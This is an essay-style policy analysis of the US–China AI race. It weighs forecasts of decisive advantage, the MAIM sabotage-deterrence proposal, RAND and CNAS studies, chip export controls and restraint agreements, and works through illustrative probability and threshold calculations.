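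The main objection to Ding is that his cases unfolded over decades and people had to do all the adapting, whereas AI that could do an engineer's work might help a country adopt it. Anthropic expects a government to be able to put a new military capability into use "in weeks, not years". That is plausible for hacking, which needs no new factory, but much less plausible for a new network of underwater sensors, which people must build, lay across an ocean and learn to trust.

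Nuclear weapons are the hardest test of a decisive advantage, because a country that can still destroy the leader's cities does not have to obey it. Suppose a rival has 100 missile launchers, hidden at sea and on land, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, at least one launcher will survive 63 per cent of the time. Missile defence that stopped nine out of ten surviving launchers from hitting anything would raise the attacker's chance of escaping unharmed from 37 to 90 per cent. But a rival that expected this could build 200 more launchers, which would cut that chance to 74 per cent. The attacker would also be relying on numbers it had never tested in a real war.

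Pruet and colleagues explain how AI might make submarines unsafe. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times as fast by 2030, the science in 2040 would be about where planners now expect it to be in 2130. But the same AI could help to hide submarines. Edward Geist argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI may be as useful for deceiving an enemy as for finding its weapons. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), also doubt that AI will give any country enough confidence to attack a major nuclear power.

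When only the United States had atomic bombs, its lead looked decisive, yet the Soviet Union still helped the communists take over Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin. American leaders could have destroyed Soviet cities, but they could not use that power to get their way in every dispute. Superintelligence might give its owner more options than the atomic bomb did, but Aschenbrenner's case depends on the owner being able and willing to use them.

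### Putting the forecasts together

The numbers below are invented, but they show how the forecasts combine.

| Forecast | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI that can do most AI research arrives by 2030 | 50% |
| One country is then at least six months ahead | 60% |
| The lead grows until it is worth many years | 30% |
| The leader can impose its will on nuclear-armed rivals | 20% |

Multiplying the forecasts' probabilities gives 1.8 per cent, but that calculation assumes the forecasts are independent. Three of them are not, because they all depend on how much AI can speed up research. If the speed-up is enormous, AGI will probably come sooner, a lead will grow faster, and new weapons will arrive before a rival can respond.

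Suppose, for example, that there is a 20 per cent chance of a "fast" world and an 80 per cent chance of a "slow" one. In the fast world the four probabilities are 90, 60, 90 and 60 per cent. In the slow world they are 40, 60, 15 and 10 per cent. Averaged over both worlds, each forecast is as likely as in the table. But the chance that all four come true is 29 per cent in the fast world and 0.4 per cent in the slow one, or about 6 per cent overall. A person who treated the forecasts as independent would have underestimated that chance by a factor of more than three.

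Other connections lower the overall figure. In a fast world China would have more reason to steal American models and would gain more from each theft, so a six-month lead might be harder to keep. If the chance of keeping it were only 30 per cent in the fast world, and enough higher in the slow world to keep the average at 60, the overall figure would fall to about 3 per cent.

About 95 per cent of the danger in the 6 per cent estimate comes from the fast world, so evidence about whether AI is speeding up research is far more useful to a government than another comparison of American and Chinese models. That evidence also changes the estimate sharply, so waiting for it may be very valuable, provided it arrives before the acceleration has gone too far.

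The 6 per cent is the chance that some country gains a decisive advantage. The United States is more likely to gain it because it is ahead. If the United States did so in 85 per cent of these cases, an American government would face about a 0.9 per cent chance that China gains the advantage, and a Chinese government would face about a 5 per cent chance that the United States does. Neither figure includes the probability of forecast 2, that the leader would use its advantage against the other country. On these figures, the argument that AI leads compound gives Beijing a stronger reason for preventive action than it gives Washington. Fear of a compounding lead is also behind MAIM, or mutual assured AI malfunction, the proposal that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage.

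### No test to watch for

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, compares the AI race to the nuclear race of the late 1950s and early 1960s and calls for a new détente based on AI arms control. The comparison is less helpful for forecasting. In September 1949, days after the first Soviet bomb test, an American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from it, so officials who had forecast a later date knew they had been wrong.

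No agreed event would show that a country had reached AGI. Negele and colleagues note that people use the term inconsistently and that some reject it. A company could announce AGI to attract investors, or keep it secret and use the system for its own research. Even its developers might be unsure. Pruet and colleagues explain that a model that fails at a task may succeed when it has more computing power to work on it. So a forecaster whose predicted date passes can say that AGI has secretly arrived, and a government that wrongly suspects a rival of having it can't easily discover the mistake.

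An advocate of urgent action could make up for some of this by naming the signs in advance. These might include a rise of 28 points in a year on Epoch's index, double the recent rate, or a gap between American and Chinese models of more than 14 months, the largest Epoch had recorded by the end of 2025. Both would be easy to check, but only for models that companies let outsiders test.

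## Weighing action against a rival's AI programme

A government that fears a rival's AI programme can ban exports of advanced chips to the rival, sabotage its research or attack its data centres. As with other preventive measures, a mistaken export ban does the least harm and a mistaken attack the most, especially if the rival has nuclear weapons.

### Deterring a bid for dominance by threatening sabotage

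The best-known case for threatening sabotage is mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state has reason to fear a rival's superintelligence project because the rival may be able to dominate everyone else if it keeps control of its AI, and the AI may endanger everyone if it doesn't. They expect states to disable such a project before finding out which will happen, and they think a government that understands this will not try for a monopoly.

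MAIM is therefore partly an argument against an American bid for dominance. A commission that advises Congress on China had suggested a "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that satellites would easily spot the site, and that China would not wait passively for the United States to finish.

They find the threat believable because the largest AI projects are hard to protect. Building a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long, and spies and hackers could still get in. They describe responses that escalate from espionage and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, missile strikes and wider hostilities, though they think missile strikes are probably unnecessary. To prevent escalation, they want governments to make clear in advance how they would respond, build data centres far from cities, and let inspectors check whether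 a project is dangerous or an ordinary commercial service.

MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, under which a state holds back from a nuclear attack because it would be destroyed in return. Under MAIM, a state would sabotage a rival's AI programme before the rival had attacked anyone, so MAIM is a standing threat of preventive action. As precedents, Hendrycks and colleagues mention Bertrand Russell's proposals for dealing with the Soviet Union and the American debate about China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did not attack in either case, so these are poor evidence that states will "act to disable" what they see as a threat.

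Critics doubt that a government would know when to act. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that intelligence about a rival's AI would rarely be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that lax security at most AI laboratories leaves their information exposed to well-resourced states. But a government can have a laboratory's files and still misjudge where the research is heading. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* expects China to track American projects competently, but notes that doubts about whether today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence seem more common among influential people in China than in the United States.

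The critics also ask what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as a red line, but a laboratory could approach that line gradually. In the earlier example, AI that did 80 per cent of the research 20 times as fast made the whole process about four times as fast, with people still doing the rest. David Abecassis, another critic, warns that the last stage could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months or years, and that inspections could support earlier red lines.

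Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a red line need not be precise. American generals have said that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. But a grid failure would be obvious, whereas a laboratory could automate its research without outsiders noticing. In the earlier model of secret arming, good detection prevented both arming and mistaken attacks, and poor detection led to both. That result supports their case for inspections better than their defence of ambiguity.

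A threat may fail to deter a state even if everyone understands it. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a state that gives in loses its programme, and would lose about the same if it carried on and was sabotaged. Suppose that, compared with giving in, success would be worth 100 to the state and a failed project would waste 5. The state should then carry on unless the chance of being stopped is above 100/105, or 95 per cent. If sabotage caused another 50 in losses, this threshold would fall to 65 per cent, but the saboteur would have to threaten something closer to war.

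Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe that a state expecting a strong response would carry on whatever the consequences. Even if it did, they argue, having to spend money on protecting its project would slow it down. They add that refusing inspections and fortifying data centres would confirm a state's "belligerent intentions". This inference is dangerous because a state that expected sabotage would fortify its data centres even if it had no such intentions. Iraq in 2003 and Iran in 2026 both had reasons for secrecy other than an active weapons programme.

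Mazarr and his colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other so anxiously that it sees threats everywhere. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a race for superintelligence would create this danger even if nobody had proposed MAIM. The fear would exist anyway, but a government that announces it is ready to sabotage its rival adds to it. In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran, unlike China, had no nuclear weapons, and five months later the United States and Israel were at war with it again.

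### What the CNAS study recommended

The Washington think tank CNAS published Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* on 27 August 2026. Stokes, a former White House official, assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is close or already exists, then considers what the United States and China might do. None of his nine recommendations is to attack China, although news outlets announced in September headlines that he wanted to bomb Chinese data centres.

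| What Stokes recommends | What he lists as possible options |
|---|---|
| Rehearsing a decision to intervene against a Chinese AGI project, including the timing and the method | Sabotage by infiltration or cyberattack |
| Preparing to copy or steal AGI technology if China gets it first | Attacks with missiles and bombs |
| Tracking the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems | |
| Talks with allies and China that cover AGI | |
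| Keeping American technology from helping China's AI development | |

The options on the right come from the body of the study, as quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. Stokes calls a missile attack the "most dangerous" option, with the greatest risk of escalation, but the headline presents it as advice. An AI-generated summary on the OECD's website, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), made the same mistake and reported that the supposed recommendation was widely criticised as reckless.

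Stokes also told an online event that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such measures, according to the Chinese-language news site 华侨网. That amounts to asking them to plan for preventive action, though not to take it.

His own analysis gives a reason to hesitate. He argues that building AGI first would not guarantee dominance, because a country would still have to turn it into wealth and military power at a reasonable cost. He also says that AGI may arrive so gradually that nobody can tell when it has. If so, a government might not know whether its window for an attack was closing or had already closed.

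An opinion article in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, said that talk of using force against civilian infrastructure was "indistinguishable from terrorism". It warned that the idea could become policy because CNAS has advised the US government for years and its staff move in and out of official jobs. 华侨网 also condemned the study but pointed out that a think tank's report is not a government decision. Both accounts presented Stokes as advocating the strikes. Chinese officials who read only such accounts may overestimate how close the United States is to attacking, which would give them more reason to hide their data centres or prepare an attack of their own.

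### Why a forecast of dominance gives both sides a reason to strike

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a study later published by the American research institute RAND, Burdette and Demelash (2025) looked more closely at when fear of AGI might lead to war. They set aside whether AGI is technically possible and asked what leaders would do if progress towards it continued. The four variables in the RAND version, as listed in the AI research newsletter Import AI, correspond closely to the inputs used here.

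| Variable in the RAND study | Corresponding input |
|---|---|
| The kind of power shift leaders expect | Forecast 1, and the size of L |
| How well preventive measures would work | e, the share of the risk removed |
| What those measures would cost | C, and f, the chance of provoking a disaster |
| How inevitable conflict with the rival seems | Forecast 2 |

The researchers applied these variables to three scenarios for preventive military action. The final version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, concludes that war is unlikely, but that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

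That ordering is plausible. A state that already has AGI knows that it works and what it can do, while a state trying to stop a rival has to act on a forecast. The state with AGI may also have better weapons, which would make its attack more effective and retaliation less dangerous, and it would know that this advantage will disappear if the rival catches up. But the United States was in a similar position with the atomic bomb between 1945 and 1949 and did not attack, which is consistent with the finding that such wars are unlikely.

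MAIM rests on the opposite concern, that states will attack to prevent a monopoly. Both views could be partly right, because RAND's finding is about open attack, while MAIM begins with espionage and covert sabotage. A state might often be willing to use these methods against a project even if it would never dare to bomb it.

The RAND study also finds that an attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they think the change will be rapid and the first state to get AGI will stay ahead. Fearon's model shows why such a forecast would alarm the state that is behind. In the earlier example, the declining state has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war now, and the whole prize is worth 10. If its rival will be certain to win from next year, peace lets the declining state keep the prize only for this year, which is worth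 1. War now is worth 6 minus the damage it does, so the state should fight unless the damage would exceed 5, half the value of the whole prize.

A conventional war might do less damage than that, but a nuclear war would do far more. The prospect of nuclear war is the main reason to expect restraint, which is why a forecast that AI will let one side escape nuclear retaliation is so dangerous.

The state that is ahead can reason in a similar way. If it believes its lead will soon bring dominance, it will expect its rival to believe so too and to attack before that happens, so it might strike first in what it considers self-defence. TechRadar asked whether China would also be justified in bombing American data centres. On these forecasts, China would have the stronger case, since the United States is more likely to achieve dominance first. An American official who describes AI as a race for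 permanent dominance may win support for a larger research budget, but Chinese officials can cite the same speech to argue for sabotage.

Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays, considers whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the race itself. During that period, leaders would have the least evidence about what a rival was building. But leaders who believed a lead could be decisive would think that waiting for certainty meant waiting too long.

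### Do export controls gain time?

The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China. To evaluate this as preventive action, one has to estimate how much more advanced China's AI programme would be if it could buy the chips freely. The size of the American lead is not enough to show how much difference the restrictions make.

The Cipher Brief argues that America's lead in AI has shrunk from more than a year to two or three months despite strict chip controls. Most independent estimates from 2026 put the lead at roughly six to nine months. A shrinking lead would not prove that the controls had failed, because without them the lead might have disappeared. But America has a 16-fold advantage in AI computing power, probably due in part to the controls, and this has produced a lead of only months. That suggests restricting chips delays a rival less than one might expect.

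One reason is that Chinese companies have evaded controls by smuggling chips and renting computing power in other countries. CNAS's *Unpacking the Remote Access Rule* describes an interim US Commerce Department rule on such remote use. The rule is needed because a government that controls where a chip goes may still not control who uses it.

Chip controls are less able to stop distillation, because it requires access to an American model's answers rather than to chips. In written testimony to a congressional committee on China, Kyle Chan said that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had documented large distillation campaigns. American companies have begun sharing information to prevent them. If ChinaTalk is right that distillation and other help from American research have roughly halved China's lag, better security at American laboratories could delay China as much as another round of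 chip restrictions.

Chinese companies have also made up for some of the chips they lack by making their models more efficient. Chan says they work harder at this than American companies, largely because they have to. They will keep those methods even if the United States later lifts the ban. Replacing the chips themselves has been much slower, if Huawei's output really was only about 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026. By late 2026, the controls had probably delayed China, though nobody had shown by how much, and they had also pushed Chinese companies to become better at research.

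A government can lift a ban on chip exports, but it can't recall chips already sold. Uncertainty is therefore a reason to restrict exports first and learn more, whereas it is usually a reason to wait before acting. However, a long ban gives China time and motive to build its own chip industry, which the United States could not undo by resuming sales.

Export controls do relatively little damage, so a lower probability of the threat can justify them, but the government still needs evidence. It has to show that China might use AI to do serious harm, that the controls would delay China, and that the United States would use the time well. It also has to consider whether the controls could provoke an attack, as the oil embargo on Japan helped to do in 1941. A shortage of chips is less urgent than a shortage of oil, since a country can keep using the chips it has. But if Chinese leaders expected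 AI to settle the balance of power within two years, and they could not get around the ban in that time, they would see a deadline to act. Taiwan would be an obvious place to do so, since it supplies much of the world's advanced chips.

### Making the race less dangerous

A state can reduce the danger from a rival's AI without stopping the rival. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare to get through the arrival of AGI safely, whoever develops it first. The country would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and build defences against new weapons that a rival's AI might produce. They do not present this as a way to win the race or slow it down.

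This plan is attractive because it does not depend on a forecast of who will be ahead. In the threshold calculation, better defences reduce L, the harm the United States would suffer if China got there first. They also reduce how much China could achieve by attacking American data centres. The plan is weakest if AI improves so quickly that new weapons appear before anyone has built defences against them, which is also the case that most worries advocates of sabotage.

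Mazarr thinks that case is unlikely. He expects superintelligence to develop through many small steps and to help more in some fields than in others, so neither country would suddenly gain an advantage in everything. He wants the United States and China to promise formally not to attack each other's AI programmes. He also wants the United States to improve its intelligence, keep investing in AI and make its society more resilient. He concedes that leaders may act because they believe dominance is near, even if they are wrong.

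Mazarr and the advocates of MAIM disagree about whether data centres should be easy to attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors want formal understandings that neither side will fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972. Mazarr would protect them, spread them out and hide some of them. Protection makes an attack less tempting because the attack would achieve less, but hiding a data centre makes it harder to reassure a rival about what is inside. A government could get much of the benefit by protecting its data centres while still letting inspectors visit.

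Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask whether the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It could promise this publicly, so that breaking the promise would damage its reputation. It could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its AI models follow, or take steps that would make using AI this way difficult or impossible.

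Patell and Guest give two reasons why other countries might not believe the promise. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that AI could make breaking the promise so rewarding that the damage to America's reputation would seem trivial. An aggressive government could pretend to be restrained until it had the advantage. The second, the type shift problem, is that intentions can change. A president who sincerely made the promise might lose the next election, or might find overwhelming power harder to refuse than expected. Both are forms of Fearon's commitment problem, and they do not claim to have solved them for a country that is certain to become dominant.

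They point out that real governments are less certain. China may doubt that AI can bring dominance, that the United States will achieve it, or that the United States would use it to destroy China. A promise of restraint therefore only has to reduce China's fear enough that an attack is not worth the risk, and it may only have to last until China catches up. This makes restraint more useful than it first appears, especially if the United States begins before it has a large advantage.

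The two countries could also agree to go more slowly. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a careful pace and a faster one that neglects safety. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the first to build AGI gains 100 and the other gains 40. Countries moving at the same pace have equal chances of being first, so if both are careful, each can expect 70. A country that rushes alone is always first.

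If a rushed AGI would do 20 units of harm to each country, a country that rushes alone gets 80, compared with 70 if both are careful. Both therefore rush, and each gets 50. If the harm would be 40, rushing alone brings only 60, so neither gains by breaking an agreement to be careful. Breaking the agreement stops being worthwhile when the harm reaches 30, half the difference between finishing first and second. But even at a harm of 40, a country that expects the other to rush will also rush, because it gets 30 by rushing and nothing by holding back.

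An agreement is most likely to last if both governments think rushing AI development is dangerous and each can check that the other isn't doing it. Hendrycks and colleagues are right that a pause without verification would be fragile. They also claim that treaties need the threat of force, but this is true only while countries would gain by cheating.

US–China talks had made some progress by the end of 2026. In May, Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. In June, Ferguson still saw little sign of an agreement on AI arms control. After Trump and Xi met again in September, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). These arrangements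 could keep either country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but they do not limit how fast either develops AI or allow inspections of its laboratories.

### A worked judgement

The numbers in this calculation are illustrative. Suppose an American government is considering chip controls, covert sabotage and an attack on Chinese data centres. The earlier example gave a 0.9 per cent chance that China would gain a decisive strategic advantage. If there is a 50 per cent chance that China would then use it to end American independence, the chance of both, p, is 0.45 per cent. Let L be 10,000, the value used earlier for threats to national survival. The threshold is again (C + fL)/((e + f)L).

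| Measure | Cost (C) | Share of risk removed (e) | Chance of provoking a disaster (f) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | 5 | 20% | 0 | 0.25% |
| Covert sabotage | 10 | 20% | 1% | 5.2% |
| Attack on data centres | 30 | 50% | 10% | 17% |

The chip controls are only narrowly justified. If smuggling and distillation halved their effect, so that they removed only 10 per cent of the risk, the threshold would rise to 0.5 per cent and the controls would no longer be justified. The same would be true if they had more than about a one in 2,500 chance of provoking a disaster. Evidence about evasion, and about how desperate the controls might make China, therefore matters more here than another estimate of the American lead.

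A government could also support the controls without believing that AI would give China a decisive advantage. Suppose it fears only that better AI would give China a military edge, which it counts as a loss of 100. The controls are then worthwhile if the chance of that loss is above 25 per cent. This threshold is higher than the one for a decisive advantage, but the smaller loss is also more likely. If the government puts the chance at 30 per cent, it should support the controls.

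The attack is far from justified. Even if it had no chance of provoking a disaster, its threshold would be 0.6 per cent, above the 0.45 per cent chance of the threat. As before, raising L would not justify it while f stayed at 10 per cent.

Several things would have to change together to reverse this result. Suppose the government learned that AI was accelerating as it does in the earlier "fast" world, and that China was at least six months ahead. If the other probabilities for that world stayed the same, China would have about a 49 per cent chance of gaining a decisive advantage, and p would be about 24 per cent. The attack would then pass. But it would fail again if its chance of provoking a disaster were above about 16 per cent, or if it removed less than about 32 per cent of the risk. The assumption that it would remove 50 per cent is generous, since peacetime attacks on nuclear programmes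 have usually gained only modest delays.

Passing the threshold would show only that the attack was better than doing nothing. On these numbers, the attack would be worth 428 and covert sabotage 400. If the attack's chance of provoking a disaster were 11 per cent instead of 10, sabotage would be the better choice. A government would also have to compare both with waiting, improving its defences and seeking an agreement.

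The Chinese government can make the same calculation. It faces about a 5 per cent chance that the United States will gain a decisive advantage. If it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the Americans would use that advantage to end China's independence, its p is 2.5 per cent, too low to justify sabotage. In the fast world, p rises to about 12 per cent, easily enough to justify it. If American restraint then lowered Beijing's estimate of the chance of such use to 20 per cent, p would fall to about 5 per cent, slightly below the threshold for sabotage.
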